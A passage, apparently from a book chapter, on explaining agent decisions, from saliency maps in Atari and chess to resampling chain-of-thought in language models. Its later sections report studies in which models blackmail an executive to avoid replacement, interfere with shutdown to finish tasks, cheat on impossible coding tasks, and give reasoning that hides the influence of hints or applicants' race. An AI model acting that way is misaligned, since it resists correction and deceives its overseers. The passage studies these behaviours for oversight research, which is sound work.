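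This result means the map can't be used as evidence that the agent aims at tunnels in general. The agent may still aim at one sometimes, because the test measured the highlighting rather than where the agent sent the ball.

In Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, maps strongly highlight the displayed score. One explanation is that the agent uses the score to keep its place in a memorised route. Atrey and colleagues changed the display in four ways:

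- resetting it to zero every few steps
- replacing it with random numbers every few steps
- fixing it at one value
- making it count down from 3,000

All four changes affected the agent's reward, typically because it died early. The agent therefore did depend on the score, which is consistent with the map. But the highlighting hardly changed even when the agent played much worse, so someone watching the map could not have told that it was playing badly. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in highlighting was between 0.04 and 0.27.

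Atrey and colleagues also had the impression that the saliency maps highlighted enemies as they approached the player. Measurements from 1,000 frames showed no consistent relationship between the enemies' distance and the highlighting, and moving the enemies closer made almost no difference to it.

They concluded that maps are useful for suggesting explanations but not for confirming them. Their experiments covered only two games and one type of agent, so they can't show how often such claims are wrong. But they do show how to check a claim, by changing the thing it is about and watching the agent. Editing the game also avoids a weakness of perturbation maps, which blur or cover parts of the screen, creating images the game would never produce.

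### Scoring the chosen move

One problem is that a Q-value combines how good the situation is with how good the action is. In chess, losing a queen makes almost every move worse, so a map based on the change in one Q-value will highlight the queen even if the queen has nothing to do with the chosen move. Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, designed SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution) to avoid this.

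Puri and colleagues give the example of a position in which the chess program Stockfish moves a white bishop to b6, trapping Black's queen and rook. A white knight protects the bishop there. The white queen plays no part in the trap. A black pawn on c6 makes a different bishop move, to b4, less attractive, but doesn't affect the value of the move to b6. They want the saliency map to highlight the knight, but not the white queen or the pawn.

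SARFA removes one piece at a time, turning the state s into s′, and measures two things. The first is *specificity*, or how much the removal hurts the chosen move â relative to the alternatives. The method converts Q-values into shares that add up to 1:

P(s, â) = exp Q(s, â) / Σ exp Q(s, a)

Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â)

The second is *relevance*, or how little the removal disturbs the other moves among themselves. The method computes shares again, leaving out the chosen move, and measures how far they shift:

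D = Σ P_rem(s′, a) × ln[P_rem(s′, a) / P_rem(s, a)]

K = 1 / (1 + D)

K is 1 if the balance among the other moves stays the same, and falls towards 0 as it changes. The piece's score is the harmonic mean of the two measures, which is low if either one is low:

score = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

Suppose an agent can choose between three moves, A, B and C, with Q-values of 2, 1 and 0, so it picks A. The table shows the effect of removing a queen that raises the Q-value of every move, a knight that raises A's, or a pawn that lowers B's.

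| Piece removed | New Q-values (A, B, C) | Δp | K | Score | Agent's new choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | 1, 0, −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | A |
| Knight | 0, 1, 0 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.62 | B |
| Pawn | 2, 3, 0 | 0.41 | 0.85 | 0.55 | B |

The queen correctly scores 0, because losing it lowers the value of every move by the same amount. This improves on maps that use the Q-value of only one move, which would give the queen a score of 1.

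The pawn is a harder test. Relevance is supposed to lower the pawn's score, because the pawn affects B rather than A. But the pawn explains why the agent chose A rather than B as well as the knight does, since removing either piece makes the agent switch to B. In this case, relevance lowers the pawn's score only from 0.58 to 0.55, which is too small a change to matter.

The discount can be much larger than this, and it is largest when a piece makes an otherwise excellent move look hopeless. Suppose moves A, B and C have Q-values of 2, 1 and −5, and C is terrible only because of the pawn. Without the pawn, C would be worth 4 and the agent would choose it. The pawn would score 0.76 without the discount, but SARFA gives it only 0.25.

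That is a serious fault in a tool for catching bad choices, because agents often go wrong by rejecting a good option for a bad reason. If the museum's agent deletes a folder because it wrongly believes that the archive is full, the belief rules out archiving but doesn't make deletion any more attractive. SARFA would therefore tend to discount the belief, although it is the entire reason for the deletion.

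One could reply that a chess position has dozens of legal moves and that almost every piece holds back some of them, so a map without the discount would highlight most of the board. That is true, but naming a foil *f* solves the same problem without hiding anything relevant to the question. The score is then the change in the chosen move's lead over the foil:

[Q(s, â) − Q(s, f)] − [Q(s′, â) − Q(s′, f)]

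With B as the foil in the first example, the queen scores 0, and the knight and the pawn both score 2.

SARFA can also mark preconditions. In another position, Stockfish sacrifices its queen to force checkmate. The map highlights the rook that will deliver the checkmate and the bishop that guards the escape square, which are good reasons for the sacrifice. It also highlights the queen, which is a precondition because the move would be impossible without it.

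To test SARFA, Puri and colleagues assembled 100 chess puzzles, each with one correct move, and asked three strong players to mark the pieces that mattered for that move. SARFA matched the majority judgment of these experts more closely than two earlier methods did. It scored 0.92, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the score didn't change when the researchers removed a random unimportant piece from each puzzle. They also tested the saliency maps with chess players who were solving puzzles.

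Agreement with experts is only indirect evidence about the agent, because Stockfish may favour a move for reasons the experts don't see. Since the experts marked the pieces that mattered for correct moves, the puzzles don't test whether the maps reveal the reasons for a mistake.

Puri and colleagues acknowledge other limits of their method. It can't mark an empty square, even if the move depends on that square being empty. It also removes pieces one at a time and ignores how they interact, so it can miss overdetermined reasons, just as the removal test does.

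*Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) tested SARFA and four other methods on agents for four games. One of the four, Noise Sensitivity, adds up the changes in the agent's outputs across all actions. Its maps hardly changed when Huber and colleagues scrambled the output layer, which affects the agent's decision most directly. When they changed the method to score only the chosen action, its maps became far more sensitive to that layer. This supports Puri and colleagues' case for specificity.

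In a second test, Huber and colleagues blacked out the screen, uncovered it gradually, starting with the pixels each method ranked highest, and tracked how quickly the agent's preference for its original action recovered. SARFA did best in three of the four games. Simple occlusion, which covers one patch at a time, was better at finding what made the overall situation valuable, such as the displayed score.

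These rankings depended on the colour used to cover parts of the image. When Huber and colleagues used random colours instead of black, randomly generated maps beat every method in two games on the same measure of preference, although changing how SARFA altered the image improved its results. Their description of SARFA also sets K equal to D rather than 1 / (1 + D), which would give a piece a higher score for disturbing the other moves. This may only be an error in the write-up, but if their code does the same, they tested a different method.

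### Why this word rather than that one

At every step, a language model chooses among tens of thousands of *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, give the example of a model that continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Ordinary saliency maps usually put the most weight on the last word, "from". That word explains why the next one ends in "-ing", but not why the model chose "barking" over "crying" or "walking". Its role is much like that of write access in the museum example.

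Yin and Neubig therefore compute maps for the difference between two scores. If q is the model's score for a token, *t* is the token it chose and *f* is the foil, the contrastive gradient for input word x_i is

∂[q(t) − q(f)] / ∂x_i

They also erase one word at a time and measure the change in the same difference, as the formula with a foil does for chess pieces. The word "dog" now explains why the model wrote "barking" instead of "crying", and "stop" explains why it didn't write "walking". The contrastive gradient of the museum agent's scores for deleting and archiving is 0 for write access and 3 for the label.

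To test their maps, Yin and Neubig used pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "Many teenagers were helping themselves" and "Many teenagers were helping herself". Grammar determines which earlier word decides between the two, here "teenagers". For GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, contrastive maps generally matched the deciding word better than ordinary maps, which sometimes did no better than random scores. The advantage tended to be larger when the deciding word was further back in the sentence. The test assumes that the models follow the grammatical evidence, so it would penalise an accurate map of a model that used another cue.

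In another test, ten graduate students predicted which of two words GPT-2 would choose. They were right 61% of the time without a saliency map, 63–64% with ordinary maps and 65–66% with contrastive ones. Contrastive maps were not much help when GPT-2 had chosen the wrong word, the cases an overseer would care about most. In those cases, students using them were right only 52% of the time, barely better than guessing.

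Researchers use the same contrast when they look inside a model. In *activation patching*, they run a model on two inputs, copy some of its internal values (its *activations*) from one run into the other, and see how the output changes. They often measure the change in the difference between two tokens' *logits*, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. For logits z and probabilities p,

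ln(p_t / p_f) = z_t − z_f

because the conversion divides both by the same total, which cancels. Anything that raises both tokens equally has no effect on the measure.

An engineer could run the museum's agent once on "Temporary exhibitions" and once on a folder with a harmless name, then copy the activations that encode the label from the second run into the first. In the example above, deletion's lead over archiving would drop from 2 to −1, which would locate the misreading. Copying activations that encode a lack of write access would leave the lead at 2, even though the agent would then do nothing. The engineer therefore has to check which option scores highest as well as the difference between deletion and archiving. Patching also doesn't reveal what an activation means, which requires tools that translate activations into words.

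*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) uses contrastive maps to examine why language models ranked a wrong token above the right one when they made mistakes on realistic benchmarks. In many cases the maps showed a meaningful pattern, such as the model giving too little weight to relevant context. They did not explain a considerable share of the failures, especially in mathematical reasoning.

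Saliency maps are harder to use when a mistake builds up over many steps, with no single token at which the model goes wrong. An agent that reasons in writing before it acts may decide to delete something several sentences before it writes the command. A map for the word "delete" could then at most highlight the sentence in which the agent made that decision.

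## Resampling the written reasoning of language-model agents

Language-model agents often write out their reasoning before they act. This *chain of thought* can include a motive as well as the sentence in which the agent settles on an action. The stated motive may not be why the agent acted, because an agent can have a reason for an action without acting on it, as Davidson argued about people. Suppose the museum's agent had written "Keeping this drive clear is my top priority" just before it deleted "Temporary exhibitions". A language model writes such a sentence the same way it writes the command, one token at a time from all the text so far. Both may result from something earlier in the text, in which case the stated motive played no part in the deletion.

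An explanation is *faithful* if it reports the factors that produced the behaviour. *RFEval* (2026) counts reasoning as faithful only if it supports the same side as the answer and adding contrary reasoning changes the side the model takes. Testing whether the reasoning influences the answer requires an experiment, because reading the two shows only whether they agree.

### The blackmail scenario

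Many such experiments use a scenario that Lynch and colleagues published in 2025. A language model plays Alex, an email assistant at an invented company. Alex learns from emails that the company is about to shut it down and replace it, and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. Alex can accept the decision, argue against it, or threaten to expose the affair. Models that choose blackmail often write things like "My primary goal is survival" in their reasoning, which makes self-preservation look like their motive.

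Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, tested that conclusion on two Qwen models, a Nemotron version of Llama, and DeepSeek-R1. For each model, they collected 20 transcripts that ended in blackmail. They split the reasoning into sentences and had another language model label each sentence by its function, such as assessing the situation, identifying leverage, stressing urgency, stating a wish to survive, or making a plan.

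They then cut each transcript just before a given sentence and let the model write the rest again, 100 times. A judge model sorted the endings into explicit blackmail, veiled threats, whistleblowing, deception, professional appeals and acceptance. If S_i is the original sentence and T_i is the one the model wrote in its place, the importance of S_i is

importance(S_i) = D_KL[ p(A′ | T_i ≉ S_i) ‖ p(A) ]

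Here p(A) is the distribution of endings with the original sentence in place, and p(A′) is the distribution when the new sentence means something different. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two distributions are:

D_KL[p′ ‖ p] = Σ p′(a) ln[p′(a) / p(a)]

The divergence is 0 when removing the sentence changes nothing. If there were only two possible endings and removing the sentence moved the chance of blackmail from 50% to 53%, the divergence would be about 0.002.

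By this measure, all kinds of sentence were about equally important. Macar and colleagues suspected that the models were repeating themselves. If they remove the sentence "I must prevent the wipe", the model may write the same thing two sentences later, much as the museum's size rule would still delete a large folder after someone fixed the label reading.

They therefore measured each sentence's *resilience*. After removing a sentence, they searched the new text for the closest match, removed that too, and continued until nothing similar came back. The resilience score is the number of rounds this took. Statements about self-preservation had the lowest scores in all four models, disappearing after about one to four rounds.

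The stricter measure uses only continuations in which the sentence's content stays absent to the end:

importance++(S_i) = D_KL[ p(A′ | T_j ≉ S_i for every j ≥ i) ‖ p(A) ]

Self-preservation sentences now scored only about 0.001 to 0.003, while plan sentences scored noticeably higher. Macar and colleagues concluded that the self-preservation sentences look more like rationalisations than causes of the decision, which seems to come from recognising the leverage and forming a plan.

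The result for survival sentences held even though the labelling rules put any plan that stressed survival into the self-preservation category, which should have raised that category's score. Inserting survival sentences into the reasoning also barely changed the blackmail rate, although there may have been little room for an increase because the transcripts were already likely to end in blackmail. Sentences expressing doubt, ethical concern or an alternative had large effects when the model itself generated them at that point, in some cases reducing the blackmail rate by as much as 100%.

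### Recognising leverage and making a plan

An agent can't threaten to expose an affair it hasn't noticed. Knowing about the affair is therefore a precondition of this kind of blackmail, and removing that knowledge would prevent it whatever the agent's reasons were. A large effect of sentences such as "Kyle is having an affair, which gives me leverage" on the rate of blackmail doesn't necessarily make the affair a reason to choose blackmail. The agent could make a polite appeal without knowing about the affair, just as the museum's agent could archive without the administrator's right it needed for deleting. Among runs in which the agent knows about the affair, that knowledge can't predict which ones end in blackmail.

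*AM-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) provides evidence that noticing an opportunity to misbehave is not enough to make an agent do so. It tested ten models in 35 workplace scenarios, each with a threat to the agent and an opportunity to misbehave. A judge model checked whether the agent's reasoning showed awareness of the threat, awareness of the opportunity, recognition that using the opportunity would be wrong, and a justification for what the agent did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 met all four conditions in 99.8% of its responses and misbehaved in almost none. Gemini 3 Flash misbehaved in 54.6% of its responses but met all four conditions in only 30%, so in at least 24% of its responses it misbehaved and its reasoning was incomplete. It may still have noticed the opportunity in those responses, because reasoning that lacked only the recognition of wrongdoing also counted as incomplete.

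Plan sentences raise a different problem because they nearly restate the act. One was "The plan is to send an email to Kyle threatening to expose his affair". Learning that this sentence led to blackmail is like learning that the museum's agent deleted the folder because it had decided to delete it. An overseer would still want to know why the agent planned the blackmail.

The stricter measure may also exaggerate the effect of such sentences. Suppose something earlier in the text inclines a model towards blackmail, so that in 90 of 100 continuations it writes a plan to blackmail and carries it out, and in the other 10 it does neither. Keeping only the continuations without the plan leaves 10 runs with no blackmail. The plan will seem to account for all of the blackmail, even if writing it down only recorded a choice the model was going to make anyway.

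This would explain why plan sentences stood out only under the stricter measure. Macar and colleagues offer another possible explanation, that repetition had hidden the effect of these sentences. In their experiment on job applications, a model rejected the candidate 99% of the time when it wrote "Therefore, the answer is no", but this concluding sentence had almost no effect because the earlier reasoning had already settled the answer.

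Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, found a similar order of events in an agent that moves through a small maze described in text. They interrupted its reasoning at many points and made it choose a direction, to see when its preference stopped changing. This typically happened about halfway through the reasoning. In 753 decisions, the agent explicitly committed to a direction in its written reasoning, and in 99.87% of them its preference had settled before it wrote the commitment, with a median lead of 523 tokens. If blackmail plans follow the same pattern, the reason for the choice comes well before the sentence that states the choice.

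### Motives that nobody wrote down

Deleting a sentence about survival from the model's reasoning leaves the threat of shutdown in the prompt. In Macar and colleagues' version, the prompt also tells the agent to consider what its situation "implies for your ability to continue pursuing your goals". That instruction and the emails about the shutdown could supply the motive even if the model doesn't write it down. The blackmail would then be overdetermined, and removing the sentence alone would not affect it.

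The prompt can greatly affect what a model does. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites an experiment in which providing a channel for escalating concerns cut the rate of blackmail from 38.73% to 1.21% across ten models.

A motive, or something that works like one, may also be present in a model's activations without appearing in its text. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) reports a pattern of activations in Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with desperation. An early version of the model blackmailed in 22% of runs on scenarios like this one. Strengthening the "desperate" pattern raised that rate, and strengthening a "calm" pattern lowered it. In coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, strengthening the "desperate" pattern led to more cheating, sometimes while the written reasoning remained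 composed and methodical. Removing and resampling sentences would miss a cause like this because no sentence expresses it.

Strengthening a pattern shows that it can increase blackmail, but not that it decided the model's ordinary choices. Anthropic also did not test the same models as Macar and colleagues. Macar and colleagues call their result on self-preservation a null finding and do not treat it as definitive. Their experiments are good evidence that the sentences about survival had little effect in these transcripts, but much weaker evidence that the threat of shutdown had little effect.

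### Comparing blackmail with a polite appeal

To find out what decided the choice, an experimenter could rerun the agent many times from the point where it has just noticed the affair and keep every ending. They could then look for what differs between the runs that end in blackmail and those that end in a polite appeal.

Suppose 60 of 100 such runs end in blackmail, 30 in an appeal and 10 in acceptance. The table shows what might happen if the experimenter removed either of two factors. The numbers are invented.

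| | Blackmail | Appeal | Acceptance | Divergence from first row | Blackmail runs per appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 60 | 30 | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| The threat of shutdown removed | 40 | 20 | 40 | 0.31 | 2 |
| The belief that appeals are useless removed | 30 | 60 | 10 | 0.21 | 0.5 |

Removing the threat produces the larger divergence because many more runs end in acceptance. But the agent still blackmails twice as often as it appeals, so the threat explains why it resists but not why it chooses blackmail over an appeal. The belief that appeals are useless explains that choice, even though removing the belief produces a smaller divergence.

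That belief is a realistic candidate because one of the emails in the scenario describes a colleague's failed attempt to persuade the executive to postpone the shutdown. An experimenter could change that email, or remove the sentences in which the agent considers it, and see whether the ratio of blackmail to appeals changes.

Macar and colleagues started only from transcripts that ended in blackmail. A consideration that turns most runs towards an appeal will be rare in such transcripts, which may leave few examples to test. Keeping transcripts with every ending avoids this problem. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) treats a similar practice, testing only the reasoning that led to correct answers, as a selection problem. Its method scores reasoning whether or not the answer was right.

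### Hints that never appear in the reasoning

Sometimes experimenters know the decisive factor because they added it themselves. Macar and colleagues gave a version of DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions, with and without a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", where B was wrong. They found 40 questions on which the hint made the model at least 10 percentage points more likely to give the hinted answer. For each question, they chose a transcript in which the model gave that answer without mentioning the professor.

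They then removed the hint from the question, kept the first few sentences of the reasoning, and had the model complete it 100 times. Repeating this with more and more sentences showed how much of the hint's effect the text carried. The share of completions giving the hinted answer usually rose gradually, without a jump at any one sentence. The hint had apparently influenced many small choices, such as which fact to recall and whether to reconsider. Across their transcripts, the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the question included a hint.

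Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning". It differs from inventing a justification after the answer is fixed, because the biased sentences do lead to the answer. An overseer looking for a false statement might not find one, and might learn little from removing any single sentence. The overseer can expose the hint's influence by comparing the model's responses to the same question with and without it.

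Their experiment on job applications found a similar pattern. Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview candidates whose résumés were identical except for names suggesting a Black or White woman or man. Its reasoning almost never mentioned race or gender. But it wrote some kinds of sentences more often for some candidates than for others, and on average these differences accounted for 77.5% of the gap in interview decisions between Black women and White men. That figure comes from a statistical model rather than an intervention, and the effect was significant for only five of the eight résumés.

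If a model rejects a job applicant after writing that they are overqualified, that sentence may well have contributed to the rejection. But the applicant's name may have made the model more likely to write that sentence. In that case, an overseer who asks only whether the sentence affected the decision would get a correct answer but miss the discrimination.

### When actions follow swapped reasoning

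Other experiments in 2026 replaced an agent's reasoning with reasoning from a different situation. In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) used an agent whose task resembled that of the museum's agent. It had to move unlocked log files to an archive without touching locked ones. They made pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked, let the agent reason about each, and then swapped the reasoning between the two.

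Neither agent moved the locked file when it had its own reasoning. When given reasoning written for the unlocked version, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 43 of 114 pairs and Qwen3.5-9B in 41 of 104, nearly the same rates as when the file was unlocked. The agents therefore acted on the reasoning even when the history in their context contradicted it.

Yet editing only the statements about the lock changed the move in just one pair. The lock may still have mattered to the agent's decision, because the edited text still contained the conclusion the agent had already drawn from the original fact. To test the fact's influence, one would have to change it and have the agent rewrite everything after it.

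Giving a model accurate facts was not enough to make it choose safely. Without reasoning, 49% of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file broke the rule about locks. A correct table of all the locks, shown just before it acted, reduced this to 32%, while its own reasoning reduced it to 6%. An explanation that cites what an agent knew may therefore leave out how the agent got from that knowledge to its decision.

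The result of a swap can depend on the model and the task. In another version, the file's lock changed once before the decision, so the agent had to work out whether the file was locked. Given reasoning written for an unlocked file, Qwen3-8B moved a locked one in 39 of 122 pairs, compared with 4 when it used its own reasoning. Qwen3.5-9B did so in 12 of 303 pairs, compared with 7 with its own reasoning.

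In the maze, too, actions mostly followed the text. When Okcu and colleagues gave the agent reasoning from another decision, it put a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 on the direction that the borrowed reasoning had led to, and only 0.13 to 0.17 on the one it had originally chosen. They also added one sentence saying that the agent's second choice was correct. The agent always switched when the probability of its eventual choice was below 0.7, and switched 62.5% of the time when it was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed its preference only 9.6% of the time. An agent's preference can therefore settle long before the agent states it and still be easy to overturn.

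These effects are much larger than in the blackmail scenario, where the handwritten sentences that Macar and colleagues added to the reasoning hardly changed the outcome. One likely explanation is that the maze agent had to choose immediately after the edit, while the blackmail models could continue reasoning and recover. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) inserted errors, random characters and unrelated text into the reasoning of nine models working on maths, science and logic problems. The models mostly still reached the right answer, although some edits made their reasoning more than three times as long. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) suggests that a model may also treat an edited step as an inconsistency in the prompt instead of following it.

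If editing a sentence has little effect, the sentence may not matter, or the model may have corrected the change. Macar and colleagues had the model write the replacement itself, which makes the second explanation less likely.

### Overriding a rule it has just stated

Even when an action follows from the reasoning as a whole, it may not follow from the rule the agent cites. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, studied agents playing Texas Hold'em poker. Before each move, the agent had to write down its estimated chance of winning, the pot odds (the share of the final pot it would have to pay to stay in), a rule, and its decision. The rule was to fold if the chance of winning was below the pot odds, raise if it was more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise call.

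In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 estimated its chance of winning at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167. The rule required a raise, since 0.42 is well above the threshold of 0.217. The agent called instead and gave the hand's "marginal strength" as its reason for not raising.

Such misapplications made up 33.4% of the errors by Haiku that Wang could classify, but only 8.4% of those by DeepSeek-Reasoner. In 99.5% of Haiku's misapplications, it chose a more cautious move than its rule required, whereas arithmetic mistakes would probably have gone in both directions. But the move differed from the stated decision in only 0.7% of cases for Haiku and 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner. An overseer who only compared the two would have found almost nothing wrong.

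The prompt told the agents to write this rule, so restating it may show only that they followed the required format. The remark about marginal strength came after the decision, so it could be a rationalisation. But an intervention suggests that caution was part of the cause. When Wang told Haiku to apply the rule mechanically and add no caveats about the quality of the hand, misapplications fell from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%. Nearly all the remaining misapplications still erred towards caution.

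## Changing the situation to find out why a language model misbehaved

Wang changed the poker agent's prompt with an instruction but let the agent write its own reasoning. Experiments like this can test for a motive that never appears in the text, because the experimenter can remove the circumstance that would give the agent that motive. For example, if the museum's agent deletes folders to keep the drive clear, it should delete fewer when the drive is nearly empty. Researchers have argued most about what such experiments show when models interfere with being shut down.

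### Models that kept themselves running

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials that Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, ran on thirteen language models. Each model had to solve a series of maths problems, using a command to request each one. Partway through, it was told that the next request would shut it down. To comply, it had to make the request anyway and leave the series unfinished. Some models instead interfered with the shutdown mechanism and kept working.

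*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials. An instruction to allow the shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Adding that the shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task left Grok 4 at 67%. Its rate fell to 2% only when the instruction was given "priority over literally any other instruction". Schlatter and colleagues also found that models were less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message.

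These results look like a wish to survive, but they could also come from a wish to finish the task. Staying on is a precondition of finishing the problems, so a model that cares only about the task has a reason to avoid being switched off.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind tested this explanation in 2025 in a similar setting, mainly on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They counted the model as complying only if its next action was to request the next problem. They ran 1,000 trials of each version.

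| What the prompt said about shutdown | When the shutdown came | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in advance | During the task | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and the model must allow it | During the task | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes precedence over all other instructions | During the task | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | During the task | 100% |
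| Nothing in advance | After the task | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 trials of each of the last three versions.

The 7% compliance rate in the first row uses a strict definition, which counts trying to submit answers early or save results as non-compliance. In the other 93% of trials, Gemini often did one of these things rather than sabotage the shutdown. When Gemini had advance notice and still failed to comply, its reasoning always mentioned finishing the task or at least not losing its work.

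### What each change can show

The precedence instruction also told Gemini to keep requesting problems, because Gemini had sometimes done nothing, treating this as the way to accept the shutdown. Part of the rise from 84% to 100% may therefore come from clearer directions on how to accept the shutdown rather than greater willingness to accept it.

A bigger difficulty is that an instruction can stop a behaviour by outweighing its cause. Suppose that a model resists whenever R is above zero, where

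R = T + S − I

T is the strength of the model's motivation to finish the task, S is the strength of its motivation to stay on for its own sake, and I is the strength of whatever pushes it toward accepting the shutdown. The table compares two invented models, one motivated only by the task (T = 3, S = 0) and one motivated only by survival (T = 0, S = 3).

| Version | I | R for the task-driven model | R for the survival-driven model |
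|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown message alone | 1 | 2, resists | 2, resists |
| Shutdown takes precedence | 5 | −2, complies | −2, complies |
| Shutdown after the task, so T = 0 | 1 | −1, complies | 2, resists |

Moving the shutdown to after the task distinguishes between the two models, which the precedence instruction can't do because it stops both. All three real models complied when the shutdown was moved, which is the best evidence in the follow-up that the unfinished task was the decisive reason.

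Rajamanoharan and Nanda accept that their results don't rule out a mild preference for survival. A model with T = 3 and S = 0.5 would also comply after the task. The last version of their experiment also asked the model outright to shut down, whereas the original only told it what the next request would do. The model's behavior may therefore have changed partly because a direct request influences it more than a notice.

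### The dispute over the clear instruction

Critics of the follow-up start from *instrumental convergence*, the idea that some aims, such as staying in operation, are useful for almost any goal. A model could work out that avoiding shutdown would help it reach its goal, still give more weight to an explicit instruction, and so behave exactly as Gemini did. The critics think this explains the results better than ambiguous instructions do, and they worry about cases where no instruction applies. A developer can't list every harmful act that might be useful to a model. For example, the instruction about shutdown would probably not stop the same model from reporting its user to the government.

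The reply is that a model can resist shutdown to finish a particular task without having a lasting wish to survive, which it would carry from one task to the next. On this view, the results are fully consistent with a motive to finish the task. They don't rule out a general wish to survive, but they aren't evidence for one. The difference matters for safety because a model that takes its goals from its instructions can also take its limits from them, and a developer could tell it to put those limits first.

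The critics answer that the danger doesn't depend on a lasting wish to stay on. If every new copy of a model works out for itself that staying on would help with its task, all the copies will tend to resist shutdown.

Both sides therefore accept much the same decisive reason for what happened in this experiment. They disagree about what that reason implies about other situations, and the experiment can't settle that because it varied only the instructions about one obstacle to one task. Researchers could learn more by giving models other goals and obstacles, with no instruction that covers the obstacle, and measuring how often the models go around it.

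Palisade's researchers also attribute the behaviour largely to a drive to complete tasks, and say they never claimed it came from a wish to survive. But they dispute how easily it goes away, because some of the models they tested still resisted when given an almost identical precedence instruction. Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's instructions in their own setting and found that they worked less well than the ones they had written themselves, so the exact wording matters a good deal.

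Palisade's researchers argue that someone who searches long enough will find a prompt that stops almost any behaviour, and probably another that produces it, so it matters how hard an experimenter searched. They say they found shutdown resistance on about the second thing they tried.

Thorstad asks instead whether agents would be hard to shut down in a catastrophe. He points out that the task involved no serious harm and that most of the trouble after clear instructions came from Grok 4, one of thirteen models. For his question, an instruction that outweighs the cause is almost as good as one that removes it, if someone gives the instruction in time.

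### Measuring changes instead of rates

Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, tried to make such comparisons more systematic. In *Propensity Inference*, they varied 12 features of 11 scenarios independently of one another and collected over 600,000 runs from 23 models. Six features were *strategic*, meaning they affected whether misbehaviour would serve the model's ends. These included a threat to replace the model and a conflict between its goals and the humans' goals. The other six included the date, the amount of irrelevant text, and instructions about acting independently.

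They fitted a model in which each feature multiplies the odds of misbehaviour, the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

odds = exp(b + c₁(F₁) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂))

Here b sets the starting level and each cᵢ gives the effect of feature Fᵢ. The strategic and non-strategic features predicted behaviour about equally well. In these scenarios, a model's behaviour depended on what it stood to gain, but also on wording and instructions unrelated to that gain.

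A high rate of misbehaviour doesn't show what caused it. If a model often resists shutdown, it may value survival, or the experimenter may have written a prompt that could push the model into almost anything. The two explanations predict different results if the experimenter removes only the threat of shutdown.

An experiment that changes the situation to find out why a model misbehaved has to keep the opportunity to misbehave. In the workplace scenarios of AM-Bench, Zhang and colleagues found almost no misbehaviour when both the threat and the opportunity were absent. But an agent can't exploit an opportunity it doesn't have, so this result partly reflects a missing precondition.

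Even a well-chosen comparison can mislead if the experimenter first adjusted the scenario until the model misbehaved. Suppose someone writes 20 versions of a scenario that includes a threat, each with a true misbehaviour rate of 10%, and runs each version ten times. At least one version will probably show a rate of 30% or more by chance. If the experimenter picks that version, removes the threat and runs it again, the rate will tend to fall towards 10%, even if the threat never had any effect. To reduce this problem, Järviniemi and colleagues tested their adjustments on randomly chosen combinations of features and randomly chosen models.

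Non-strategic wording can have very large effects. One example is the line in the blackmail scenario about the agent's ability to go on pursuing its goals. In *Understanding when and why agents scheme*, Hopman, Elstner and colleagues studied how such features of agents and their surroundings affect scheming. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on investigating misbehaviour, reports that when these researchers removed the line, Claude Opus 4.1's blackmail rate fell from 86% to 18%. The odds of blackmail fell by a factor of 28, from 6.1 to 0.22.

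The line wasn't a precondition for blackmail, because the model sometimes blackmailed without it. But without knowing how many polite appeals the model made, we can't tell from the fall in blackmail whether the line made the model resist or made it choose blackmail over an appeal.

The 86% figure also doesn't measure how often agents scheme in ordinary use. Elstner summarises results from four realistic settings in which the baseline rate of scheming was near zero, except that Gemini 3 Pro Preview schemed 3% of the time in one of them. Prompts that the researchers designed to encourage agency could produce high rates, but text from the prompts of real products rarely did. Anthropic has also reported that later models do substantially better on the original blackmail tests.

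### Predicting what a motive would lead to

A developer who catches an agent doing something alarming can use the same kind of experiment to investigate a single incident, a practice now called *model forensics*. A 2026 paper, *Model Incrimination*, sets out a two-step method and applies it in six settings where models misbehave. The investigator first reads the chain of thought for possible motives. This reasoning may be unfaithful, but at this stage it only has to suggest hypotheses. The investigator then predicts how each motive would affect the model's behavior if the setting changed, and makes the change to test the prediction. Since nobody knows the true motive, the method relies on agreement between several independent experiments.

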